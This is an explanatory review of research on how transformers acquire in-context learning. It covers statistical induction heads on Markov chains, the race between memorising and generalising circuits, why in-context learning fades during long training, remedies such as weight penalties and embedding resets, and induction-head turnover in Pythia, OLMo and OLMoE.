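Suppose the network has read A B A B A. It could count single states. B makes up two of the five, so it gets a probability of 40 per cent. The network could also count pairs. B followed both of the earlier A's, so it will probably come next. The bare count would give B 100 per cent, which is rash after only two observations. If all transition tables are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds 1 to each count:

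probability that j follows i = (times j followed i + 1) / (times any state followed i + number of states)

This gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75 per cent, which is close to the true 80 per cent. With a longer context, the pair estimate would approach 80 per cent, while the single-state estimate would approach 50 per cent because A and B are equally common in the long run.

### A new chain for every sequence

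In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on random Markov chains, mostly with two or three states. Every training sequence came from a new chain, so memorising particular chains would not help.

The transformers learned in stages. At first they gave every state the same probability. They soon began to count single states and stayed near that strategy for a long time, improving only slightly. Then their loss dropped quickly as they switched to counting pairs. A one-layer transformer never made this switch.

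By the end of training, the two-layer transformers had formed an induction circuit that does more than copy a single token. Its second layer attends to every state that has followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If the current state is A, and earlier A's were followed by B three times and by A once, the head spreads its attention over all four positions, so the prediction is about three-quarters B and one-quarter A. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

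They also tested whether learning to count single states helps transformers learn to count pairs. They trained transformers on chains where counting single states predicts no better than guessing, then tested them on the original chains. These transformers learned to count pairs much faster, without the long plateau. Learning to count single states therefore seems to delay learning to count pairs.

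In Reddy's experiments, by contrast, an early shortcut helped the induction head form. The difference may come from what each shortcut does to the first layer. Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the first training steps make this layer favour the current state. That helps with counting single states, but an induction head needs the previous state. They also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour states an odd number of steps back, although only the state one step back is useful. They found this pattern in real transformers too, which suggests that the simplified model captures part of what happens in them.

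When the next state depended on the two before it, transformers with three heads per layer went through one more stage. They counted single states, then pairs, then triples. Transformers with one head per layer did no better than counting pairs.

### How an induction head handles sparse evidence

An attention head that averages only over exact matches can't add the 1 in the pair formula. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways an induction head can make up for having few observations.

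The first uses the special token that many models place at the start of every sequence. If the head always gives this token the same weight, and the token contributes equally to every possible prediction, the effect is the same as adding a constant to each count.

The second uses partial matches. Suppose the next state depends on the last two. An earlier position gets a weight of e^(2β) if both states before it match the current two, e^β if one matches, and 1 if neither does. With β = 2, these weights are about 55, 7.4 and 1, so exact matches dominate if there are any, and otherwise partial matches determine the prediction. As β grows, the head increasingly counts only exact matches.

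Trained two-layer transformers used both methods. Without a start token, they relied on partial matches. With one, they came close to the best possible predictor on chains where each pair of states had next-state probabilities unrelated to any other pair's. On chains where pairs ending in the same state tended to have similar next-state probabilities, they also used partial matches and did better than every fixed constant the researchers tried.

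In the two-layer language models Adam Scherlis examined, exact one-token matching explained only part of the induction head's behavior. Weighted partial matching could explain some of the rest, but D'Angelo and colleagues showed such matching only on artificial sequences with five possible states.

### Four strategies for a fixed set of chains

If every training sequence comes from a new chain, a network has to generalise. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues instead generated every training sequence from one of a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states. A network can then also memorise the chains and use the context to identify which one generated the sequence.

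This gives four strategies. To compare them, suppose training contained only two chains, the one in the table above and one in which each state has an 80 per cent chance of repeating. The context is again A B A B A.

| Strategy | What it does with the context | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state memorising | finds the stored chains with similar state frequencies | 50% |
| Pair memorising | finds the stored chains that make the observed transitions likely | 80% |
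| Single-state generalising | counts states | 40% |
| Pair generalising | counts pairs | 75% |

In the long run, both stored chains produce A and B equally often, so single-state memorising can't tell them apart and averages their predictions of 80 and 20 per cent. Pair memorising can tell them apart because each of the four transitions in the context is four times as likely under the first chain, which makes that chain 4⁴, or 256, times as likely overall.

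Pair memorising is the best strategy for sequences from the training chains because it needs only enough context to identify the chain. But here it could never assign B a probability above 80 per cent, even if the context came from a new chain in which B always follows A.

The researchers used two tests to identify a network's strategy. They shuffled the context, which preserves how often each state appears but disrupts which states follow which. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of unseen chains.

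The networks memorised when trained on few chains and generalised when trained on many. Performance on new chains improved abruptly above 64 training chains. Around that number, networks first memorised, then switched to pair generalising, and then slowly returned to memorising, a form of the fading that later sections discuss.

At any point in training, a weighted mixture of the four strategies reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly. The researchers fitted the weights using only the training chains, and the same weights predicted how well the network would do on new ones. This is good evidence that the four strategies describe what the network does, and that the rise and fall in its performance on new chains comes from a change in the mixture.

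The number of chains needed also depended on the network and the data. When the network's vectors were four times as long, pair generalising appeared only with about 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before. With two states instead of ten, it almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain is easy to store because two numbers describe it completely. A large set of stored two-state chains also covers the possibilities so densely that one of them is nearly right for any new chain, so memorising loses little accuracy.

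### Tracing the circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuit behind each strategy in a two-layer transformer with one attention head and one MLP per layer. They used a similar task, with ten states and sequences of length 256.

They treated the transformer as a graph in which every component can send a vector to every later one. To test whether a connection mattered, they replaced the vector it carried with the vector's average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. Keeping only the important connections left a simple circuit for each strategy. With minor adjustments, transformers restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

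| Strategy | First attention layer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | averages over the context | the first MLP turns the average into a prediction |
| Single-state memorising | averages over the context | the two MLPs use the average and the current state to retrieve a stored prediction |
| Pair generalising | attends to the previous state | the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed |
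| Pair memorising | attends to the previous state | the first MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second MLP decodes the average |

Pair generalising uses a statistical induction head, as in Edelman's transformers. Most of its signals pass through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't need an MLP.

The circuit for pair memorising was new. It works in three steps:

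1. **Encode.** At each position, the first attention layer retrieves the previous state, and the first MLP turns the pair of states into a vector.
2. **Pool.** The second attention layer attends broadly over the sequence, without looking for matches, and averages these vectors. Gibson and colleagues call the result a task vector, because it identifies the chain.
3. **Decode.** The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and gives the stored probabilities for what comes next.

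The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the code for a pair were a vector for the first state plus a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. A B A B A B and A A A B B B would have almost the same average, although one alternates and the other repeats. An MLP can give the pair "A B" a code that isn't a sum of two state vectors, so the average also reflects which pairs occurred.

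To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the transformer was reading a sequence from another. The transformer then predicted as if the sequence came from the first chain. In a network trained on 64 chains, task vectors clustered by chain, and the clusters grew more separate as training continued. Further tests suggested that the vectors encode how probable each stored chain is rather than the chains' transition probabilities.

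Both pair strategies need the first layer to attend to the previous state and differ only after that step, so this half of the induction circuit forms even in networks that memorise.

Task vectors resemble the output of function-vector heads in language models, which specifies the task for the rest of the model to perform. Gibson and colleagues suggest that large models may likewise gather evidence in early layers, pool it into a task representation and decode that representation in later layers. Their experiments show how such a circuit can work but do not show that language models contain one.

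### Why the induction head forms reliably

Nearly every network with this transformer architecture starts by counting single states. If it is trained on enough chains, it then switches abruptly to pair generalising, and the time before the switch doesn't depend on the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues explained the switch with a simplified model that describes the induction head with two numbers: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer attends to matches.

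To a first approximation, neither number is useful while the other is zero, and training could just as well make both negative, which doesn't lead to an induction head. Two small biases in the data prevent this. In a random chain, the state just before the current one is slightly more likely than usual to come next, which rewards attention to the previous state. Also, if a state often follows the current one, the text up to each earlier occurrence of that state contains the current state slightly more often than usual. This rewards matching even while the first layer is still averaging over everything.

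To test the first bias, the researchers redrew the second-to-last state in every sequence, which removed the short-range correlation. As the theory predicts, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The induction head still formed, but later.

The theory also predicts that the wait for the induction head grows in proportion to N / log N when the network predicts only the last state of sequences of length N. Lengthening the sequences from 256 states to 1,024 makes the wait about 3.2 times as long. In the task that Muşat and colleagues studied, four times as many pairs would make the wait 16 times as long. Longer sequences probably lengthen the wait less here because a chain with ten states keeps returning to its current state, so a longer context also contains more matches. Experiments confirmed the prediction for plain gradient descent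 and a simple way of encoding position, but the researchers say that more sophisticated training methods behave in ways the theory doesn't capture.

### The first threshold

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. The network forms an induction head only above the first, which is at about 94 chains. Below it, the network goes from counting single states to memorising.

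Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the initial weights. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps, and few formed one between those times.

The proposed explanation is a race between circuits, like the one Reddy described. Training quickly gives more weight to whichever circuit predicts better, and that circuit then receives most of the training signal, so a small early lead can decide which one forms. Adding chains slows memorisation but not the induction head, so beyond some number of chains the induction head forms first.

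If this is right, changing the speed of either circuit should move the threshold. The researchers tried both:

- **A slower induction head.** They reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state in the first layer and left everything else unchanged. The threshold roughly doubled.
- **Faster memorising.** They told the second MLP which chain each sequence came from, so the network didn't have to work it out. The threshold rose about tenfold.

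The first test is more convincing because it changes only the course of training, not what the network can store or compute. Supplying the chain's identity also makes the memorising circuit's task easier, so that result could be partly due to something other than speed.

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) had already used a simpler task to argue that learning speed matters more than capacity. Each of K items had one of two fixed labels. The network saw N labelled items in its context and had to label another copy of one of them. Each item shared a token with its label, so one attention layer could look up the answer without a previous-token head. Alternatively, an MLP could memorise the labels. With N = 100, the network memorised the labels when K was well below about 10,000 and learned from context when K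 was well above that.

When Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items, its errors shrank fast enough to show that it could eventually memorise them all, so a lack of capacity at 10,000 items is not the explanation.

Their theory treats the two parts as separate circuits whose outputs add up. Early in training, the attention layer's ability to find the matching item, β, grows as follows:

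rate of change of β = (c / N) × w × e^β

Here w is how strongly the network uses the label it finds, and c is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. At the start, c is about one half. As the MLP memorises, c falls towards zero, and the attention layer stops learning because little error is left to correct.

The attention layer therefore receives a limited amount of training signal, measured by the sum of c over training. In the experiments with the MLP alone, this total grew roughly as K^0.7. The amount needed to learn the lookup grows in proportion to N. The threshold value of K is where the two amounts are equal, so it should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. Nguyen and Reddy measured the threshold in the full transformer at different context lengths and found an exponent of 1.41.

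This close match is strong evidence for the race, since the exponent came from a network with no attention layer. The theory also explains why outcomes near the threshold are so divided. The time to learn the lookup depends exponentially on the starting value of β, so small random differences in the initial weights can greatly lengthen or shorten it.

If some items are much rarer than others, with a Zipf exponent of 1 or less, the MLP never removes enough of the error to stop the lookup from forming. This agrees with the earlier finding that a moderate skew favours in-context learning.

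Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters in other settings. The race could also explain why a wider network needed more Markov chains before it generalised. Width may have helped it memorise faster, not just store more.

### The second threshold

An induction head that forms before the network memorises the chains may not last. With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network generalises first, but memorising can still lower its training loss, so it slowly switches to memorising. Gibson and colleagues propose that above a second threshold, the network can't store the chains well enough for memorising to lower the loss further, so the induction head stays.

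This threshold is hard to observe, because a network that hasn't memorised yet might still do so later. The researchers therefore measured how long each network took, after the induction head formed, to reach a training loss lower than pair generalising allows. They fitted the result with a curve:

time before memorising ∝ 1 / (threshold − number of chains)²

The best fit, from four networks at each number of chains, puts the threshold at about 7,000 chains. A second method uses the share of chains that the network eventually memorises, which falls steadily beyond roughly 256 chains. A straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

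Both figures are extrapolations. If the threshold is 7,000, the formula implies that a network trained on 6,500 chains takes 49 times as long to memorise as one trained on 3,500. If it is 5,000, the network trained on 6,500 chains never memorises. Telling these cases apart would take a very long training run. There may also be no true threshold, if the time keeps growing steeply but stays finite. Gibson and colleagues regard the estimates as consistent with each other, but the estimates are better evidence for a limit in the thousands than for any exact number.

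A rough count makes such a limit plausible. A ten-state chain has 90 independent transition probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000. The transformer has only about 91,000 weights, so it could memorize that many chains only approximately.

To find out which part of the circuit sets the limit, the researchers built a smaller model that could only encode, pool and decode. They measured how many training chains it could handle before it did no better on them than pair generalising. Making the encoder deeper hardly changed this number. Removing one decoder layer cut it to about a tenth, and lengthening the task vector raised it roughly exponentially. The main difficulty therefore seems to be turning a task vector into the right probabilities, not recognising the chain. The researchers infer that the full transformer has the same bottleneck, but they didn't test how these changes affect its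 second threshold.

The two thresholds may explain why some researchers found a race and others found a capacity limit. In the regression experiments, the threshold beyond which further training no longer promotes memorisation is closer to the second threshold than to the first.

The smaller model also showed that the encode-pool-decode circuit can generalise. With enough chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold a whole ten-by-ten transition table, the model did nearly as well on new chains as pair counting, although it had no induction head. With few chains, it memorised them even when the vector was long enough. So a network without an induction head hasn't necessarily memorised its training tasks, and only a test on new tasks can show whether it has.

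## When does in-context learning fade during training, and what delays it?

Several of the networks described so far learned to use their context and later went over to memorised answers. Usually the reason was plain: some training contexts lacked the answer, or memorising allowed a lower loss. Aaditya Singh, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning can fade even when the context always contains the answer. They reported this in 2023 in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, whose title gave the effect its usual name, transience. (Singh also led the later clamping experiments on induction heads.)

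### A hundred times more training

Singh's group trained the same 12-layer transformer on the Omniglot task as Stephanie Chan's original experiments, but for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. They used the settings that had most favoured in-context learning: 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, fixed labels, and only bursty sequences, which always contain the answer.

The in-context test here randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two familiar characters. Accuracy on this test was still rising when the original experiments ended, but with longer training it peaked and then slowly declined. The training loss kept falling during the decline, so the loss alone would not have shown the problem. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly.

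Each character appeared as the query often enough for the network to memorise all 1,600 labels: about a million times over 50 million steps, compared with about 10,000 times in the first 500,000. The network wasn't memorising whole sequences, since at 32 sequences per step even the longest runs covered about 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible ones.

The in-weights score probably rose so slowly because the test never includes the right label in the context, whereas training always does. When the researchers placed the right label in the context beside an unrelated character, accuracy began to rise earlier. The networks had apparently learned to use memory partly to choose among the labels in the context, and neither standard test measures this mixture of memory and context.

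When fading seems to begin also depends on how strongly context and memory conflict in the test. A stricter in-context test shows the network two familiar characters with their labels swapped, so using the context gives one answer and relying on memory gives the other. In shorter runs with a fixed, pretrained image network and 12,800 characters, accuracy on this test rose above one half and then fell, while accuracy on the standard test had not yet declined. With 1,600 characters, accuracy on the stricter test never reached one half.

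Singh's group ran each condition with only two random seeds, which behaved alike, and cut some runs short once the decline was clear. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the main result in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained networks on nearly the same task for 40 million steps, with four seeds each, and in-context learning again rose early and then gradually declined.

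### Which changes delay the decline

Singh's group then varied the network and the data one at a time:

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | about as fast |
| 10, 15, then 20 drawings per character | higher | faster |
| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | lower | faster |
| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | higher | slower |
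| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | much later | slow |
| Zipf exponent 2 | no in-context learning | – |
| Word vectors from LLaMA instead of drawings | lower and earlier | faster |

More drawings per character helped in-context learning form, as in the original experiments, but didn't help it last, whereas more characters helped with both. To compare the two directly, the researchers kept the total at 256,000 image-label pairs and used either 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each or 1,600 characters with 160 each. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters.

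They suggest that this is because each character then appears less often, which fits the earlier evidence that memorising depends on how many times a network sees an item. But the comparison may not be quite fair. Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, and they made more by rotating and mirroring these. If the 160 drawings were made this way, a network had to recognise that upright and rotated drawings of a character belonged together, which makes matching harder. In the other version, rotated copies counted as separate characters.

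Moderately skewed class frequencies also delayed the fading of in-context learning. At a Zipf exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined gently. Stephanie Chan's group had earlier found in-context and in-weights learning coexisting at this exponent, but they stopped training so early that the coexistence may not have lasted. In Singh's runs, stopping early at this exponent could also yield a network with both abilities, and the researchers knew of no other effective way to get one.

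A test closer to language used the word vectors of four LLaMA models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. One class held "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and the French word "Espagne". Two groupings per model gave eight datasets. In-context learning was harder to obtain here, and with at least one random seed it never appeared. Whenever it did appear, it faded, and sooner than with drawings.

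The researchers attribute the quick decline to the smaller dataset, which had 16,000 pairs instead of 32,000. But the dataset had twice as many classes, which should have slowed the decline. Another possible cause is that the word vectors were fixed and already well organised, so the network could start memorising at once. Bratulić and colleagues had the same problem when they used a pretrained image network and in-context learning failed to appear.

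### Wider vectors and penalties on large weights

Widening the transformer by lengthening its vectors raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. To find out why, Singh's group trained networks of different widths on data that required in-context learning, and others on data that required memorisation. Extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning, yet it protected in-context learning when both strategies were possible. The researchers concluded that the two strategies compete for space in the vectors, which the next section examines.

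Widening the model doesn't reliably preserve in-context learning, however. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a slight increase in width eliminated it. Those runs lasted only 100,000 steps and used skewed data, so they don't contradict Singh's result, but they show that it may not hold in other settings.

The most effective remedy in the study was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

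training objective = prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

As λ increased, in-context learning declined less steeply, and then stopped declining at all during the runs. In-weights learning instead rose slightly and then disappeared. Above a λ of about 0.0001, the penalty was too strong, so in-context learning faded again and in-weights learning never appeared.

The fading persisted when the penalty applied only to the attention layers' weights, but it lessened when the penalty applied only to the MLPs or only to the image network. This makes sense if the memorised labels are stored mainly in the MLPs and the image network. The penalty preserves in-context learning by suppressing memory. That would be a drawback for a language model, which has to recall facts as well as use its prompt.

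### Growing and looping the network

Kapl and colleagues tested two ways to add depth to a four-layer network. For the grown network, they duplicated the middle four layers at step 50,000 and again at step 100,000, after which all 12 layers trained independently. The looped network kept its four layers and passed each sequence through them three times. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with four and 12 layers.

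When either in-context learning or memorisation could solve the task, the grown and looped networks kept more of their in-context learning over 40 million steps than the ordinary 12-layer network, and memorised less. The researchers see this as a sign that reusing computations favours learning from context.

The ordinary four-layer network complicates that reading, because the grown network started as a copy of it and the two ended with similar scores on both tests. Growing may have preserved the behaviour of a shallow network without adding any advantage. The looped network retained about as much in-context learning as the grown one but memorised markedly less, so looping seems to have reduced memorisation without increasing the use of context. Depth looks more harmful here than in the 2023 study, which found no consistent trend, although an 18-layer network there also had a lower peak than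 a 12-layer one.

When labels were reassigned in every sequence, memorising them was useless, and all four networks reached almost 100 per cent accuracy within a million steps. The ordinary 12-layer network was the slowest to start. The deeper network could therefore learn from context, and the differences in the main experiment were in which strategy it learned.

### Words the network has never met

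The networks in these experiments lost their in-context learning over millions of steps. Anand and colleagues found that a narrower ability, which they call structural in-context learning, disappears much sooner. It is the ability to solve a task from its structure alone, regardless of what any particular word's vector contains. For example, a reader who knows neither word can tell from "The gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" is an adjective.

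To test for it, they replaced words with random vectors, which carry no stored information. Their first subjects were the MultiBERTs, a series of reproductions of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. For each saved version of a model, they trained a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives by reading the vectors in the seventh layer.
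2. They gave the model sentences of the form "The (noun) is (adjective)", with random vectors in place of both words.
3. They checked whether the classifier could still tell which was which, as it could only if the model had worked it out from the sentence.

Averaged over three models, accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end.

With real words, the models also came to rely less on the rest of the sentence. The researchers compared the seventh layer with the word vectors that enter the network, which the other words have not yet influenced. The seventh layer's advantage shrank during training, and did so faster for common words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the classifier increasingly gave each word its usual part of speech instead of the one its position implied.

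This second result is weaker evidence of a lost ability. The seventh layer's advantage must shrink once the word vectors themselves identify nearly every noun and adjective, even if the model could still use the sentence when necessary. Also, calling "happy" an adjective is hardly a mistake in a sentence as odd as "The happy is dog".

In one test, the language model Pythia-1.4B had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …" and scored a point if it gave Z a higher probability than Y. With ordinary letters, its accuracy became almost perfect. When a random vector replaced X, accuracy rose quickly early in training and then fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model had therefore become sensitive to the identity of X, which has no bearing on the answer.

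The ability may fade because training moves the vectors of known words away from their random starting values, so that a random vector no longer resembles anything the network normally receives. In a small network that the researchers examined, the ability disappeared as the vectors of nouns and adjectives began to separate into groups. The network may thus be losing its ability to handle untrained vectors. This matters less for words that a user invents, which usually consist of familiar tokens, than for tokens that are in the vocabulary but hardly ever occur in training. Language models can fail even to repeat these rare tokens.

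### Resetting the word vectors

To remedy this, Anand and colleagues replaced all the word vectors of a small network with new random ones every 1,000 steps. The network therefore kept encountering untrained vectors throughout training, and by the end it handled them almost perfectly, however skewed the word frequencies were. But it could no longer retain anything about particular words. Accuracy also dropped after each reset, and it dropped more for skewed data because the network kept starting to memorise the common words.

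The version that allowed both strategies stops the resets after a set number of steps. Resetting for longer made the network favour context, and stopping too soon sometimes failed to preserve the structural ability. The researchers also tested this method on a version of the Omniglot task with random vectors in place of drawings. The network could still use context for items it had never seen, and its use of memory for common items was about 90 per cent of the level reached with ordinary training.

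Penalizing large weights did not have this effect in the part-of-speech task, where raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference to performance on unseen words. The two remedies address different kinds of fading. In Singh's experiments, the network stopped using the context for clearly visible characters. In many of Anand's, it still used the context for familiar words after it had stopped doing so for random vectors, so there was little of Singh's kind of fading to prevent.

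Resets during pretraining would be hard to apply to an already trained model, so the researchers tried a milder version on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors at each step, and then restored the original word vectors.

| GPT-2 Large, syllogisms answered correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 93.3% | 92.3% |
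| A random vector for X | 2.0% | 92.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences left the second figure far below chance. The quick recovery suggests that the model still had most of what it needed for the task and mainly had to learn to ignore the strange vector. But the test covered only one simple form of argument and used the same kind of random vector as the fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in large-scale pretraining or helps with the rare tokens that motivated it.

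### Do language models lose in-context learning?

Singh's group did not train language models, but they suggested that language delays the fading because it has many different words with skewed frequencies, and that this might be why nobody had noticed it in large models. They were concerned about "overtraining", which means training a small model on far more data than is efficient for reaching a given loss, so that it takes little compute to run afterwards. If such models behave like the Omniglot networks, they could lose in-context learning while the loss continues to improve.

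Kapl and colleagues have since tracked language models of three sizes, with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights in their standard versions, during training on 100 to 420 billion tokens. Performance on 19 few-shot tasks, with ten examples each, improved while the token-loss difference fell.

The difference between early-token and late-token loss shrinks whenever predictions near the start of a text improve more than later ones, so a falling difference is not a sign of fading. For example, if the loss at token 50 drops from 3.2 to 3.0 nats and the loss at token 500 drops from 2.8 to 2.7, the difference falls from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the model has improved at both positions. In all of Kapl's models, including the grown and looped ones, early and late predictions both improved, and the early ones improved more.

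The rising few-shot scores are more reassuring, but not conclusive. A few-shot task such as naming capitals draws on memory as well as context, so a model could improve by learning more facts even if it made less use of the examples. Tests in which the examples contradict what the model has memorized, like the one with swapped labels, would give clearer evidence. These models also saw far fewer tokens than the small models Singh's warning was about, some of which train on trillions of tokens. Still, a broad loss of few-shot ability like the one in the Omniglot networks should have caused a decline somewhere in these curves, and the average rose.

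### Heads that stop doing induction

A language model can lose an induction head without losing the ability it contributed to. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu tracked the attention heads of three models during training. Each model uses about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE has seven billion weights in total. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo on about 3 trillion and OLMoE on about 5 trillion.

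Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token at least 50 times the average attention it gave to other positions. Each model had its first induction heads early in training. In Pythia and OLMo, 33% of the heads that were in either this first set or the final set were in both, and in OLMoE 29% were.

OLMo only gained induction heads, while OLMoE and Pythia also lost strong ones. OLMoE's two leading induction heads at first gave the right token 165 and 156 times the average attention, but by the end of training they gave it only 3 and 1 times the average, and other heads had taken over. One of Pythia's final induction heads had shown no sign of the induction pattern when the first ones formed.

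What a lost head did next determined whether it still mattered:

- **Some became attention sinks.** These heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and seem to do little else. When Pythia's induction heads first formed, deleting three that later became sinks cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on a copying task. At the end of training, deleting them made no difference.
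- **Some became duplicate-token heads.** These attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token itself instead of the token after it. Both of OLMoE's former leaders took this path, and deleting just one of them at the end of training still cost 3.1 points.

A third OLMoE head had always been a duplicate-token head, and deleting it did about as much damage. Finding the earlier occurrence of a token evidently helps the model copy what followed it, and a head that does this can have a prefix-matching score close to zero. A falling score therefore doesn't show that a head has left the circuit, let alone that the model has lost in-context learning.

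Fading in-context learning also doesn't show that a model lost an induction head, because it can happen in a model that never had one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found this in a one-layer transformer.

Turnover also depends on how the model is built. In the 3-billion-parameter grown model of Kapl and colleagues, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads that were already strong when the model had only four layers. Duplicating the layers had copied those heads to greater depths. Disabling a larger share of the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in all three.

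Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads that carry it change. The heads change in all three models, though each model's results come from a single training run. The stability is less certain. In the copying task, a pair of random tokens occurs once in a sequence of 256 tokens, and the model must complete the pair when its first token returns. At the end of training, accuracy was only about 4 to 5 per cent. Earlier in training, deleting a few heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 points in Pythia and OLMoE, so it must have been above 10 per cent then. Both models therefore seem to have become worse at this task. The decline might resemble the one Anand and colleagues found with random vectors, since random strings of tokens are also unlike ordinary text. Measuring how well the same checkpoints copy names and phrases in real documents would show whether the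 decline extends beyond random tokens.

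## Why does in-context learning give way to memorised solutions?

If memorising gives a lower training loss, that explains why a network ends up doing it, but not why the network first learns to use its context. The gating theory described earlier is one possible explanation, but it depends on irrelevant items in the context causing errors. Researchers have since proposed several explanations meant to account for both the rise and the fall of in-context learning.

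### A hybrid of context and memory

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyse, to find out which circuits change (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs. Each training sequence shows two Omniglot characters with their labels, then another drawing of one of them as the query. Each of the 12,800 characters always has the same label, so the network can label the query using either context or memory.

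Four tests distinguish the possible strategies. In this version with animals, training has always paired fox with 5, cat with 7 and owl with 2, and the query is a fox.

| Test | Context | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | fox 0, cat 1 | 0 requires the context |
| In-weights | cat 7, owl 2 | 5 requires memory alone |
| Hybrid | cat 5, owl 2 | 5 requires memory, but the network can choose from the labels shown |
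| Flip | fox 7, cat 5 | 7 means that context dominates, 5 that memory does |

In-context learning rose and then disappeared. The network then used memory to choose among the labels in the context, as in the original transience experiments. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. It needs the right label to be in the context, but not a matching image. On the hybrid test, the network preferred the right label to the other one in the context 98.7 per cent of the time. It rarely succeeded from memory alone, giving the right label on the in-weights test only 0.08 per cent of the time (chance is 0.008 per cent), even after much longer training.

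The switch was gradual. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and answers on the flip test shifted from relying on context to relying on memory.

### Two strategies that share a circuit

In the hybrid strategy, second-layer heads attend to the label that training paired with the query and copy it to the output. A one-layer network can learn to do this, but in the two-layer network the second layer still relied heavily on the first. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy on the hybrid test to 57.5 per cent, where chance is 50.

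The reason seems to be that the hybrid strategy reuses the second half of the induction circuit. While in-context learning dominates, the first layer contains previous-token heads. Later, these heads attend to their own position instead, so each label's position no longer carries information about the image before it. The second layer still does much the same job, finding the label position that matches the query and copying the label.

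To check this, Singh and colleagues took the second layer from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the network. Versions from after the second layer had first formed kept almost the same balance between context and memory as before the swap, so the first layer must have determined that balance. The induction head therefore remains after in-context learning fades, but it receives a different input.

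The shared layer also helps in-context learning to form. On data with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve, the network stayed on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. That layer might have helped because of an earlier period of in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with a network trained only on sequences like those in the hybrid test. Its second layer also helped, but only when they copied it after the network had trained on between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Before that the layer had not developed enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

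The strategies also compete. When the researchers switched the network trained on hybrid sequences to the ordinary data, in-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

In-context learning depends on the hybrid strategy, mainly not the reverse. Preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token stopped in-context learning from forming, but the hybrid strategy developed much as before. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later, when the model was retrained from the same initial weights without the three heads that had acted as previous-token heads, so it didn't depend on those heads having favourable initial weights.

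### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues summarised these results in a simplified loss:

loss = (context error + μ) × (memory error) + α × conflict

Each strategy's error is zero when that strategy works perfectly. The strategies share two of their three parts, which represent the second layer. The third part differs between them, and the conflict term penalises having both versions at once because the first layer can't fully support both strategies.

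When in-context learning is perfect, the remaining loss is μ times the memorised strategy's error. If μ is zero, no loss remains to train the memorised strategy. If μ is 0.1, the memorised strategy keeps growing and eventually displaces in-context learning. In simulations, in-context learning came first because its own part had 20 numbers to learn, compared with 160 for the memorised strategy. It then faded with μ at 0.1 but lasted with μ at zero.

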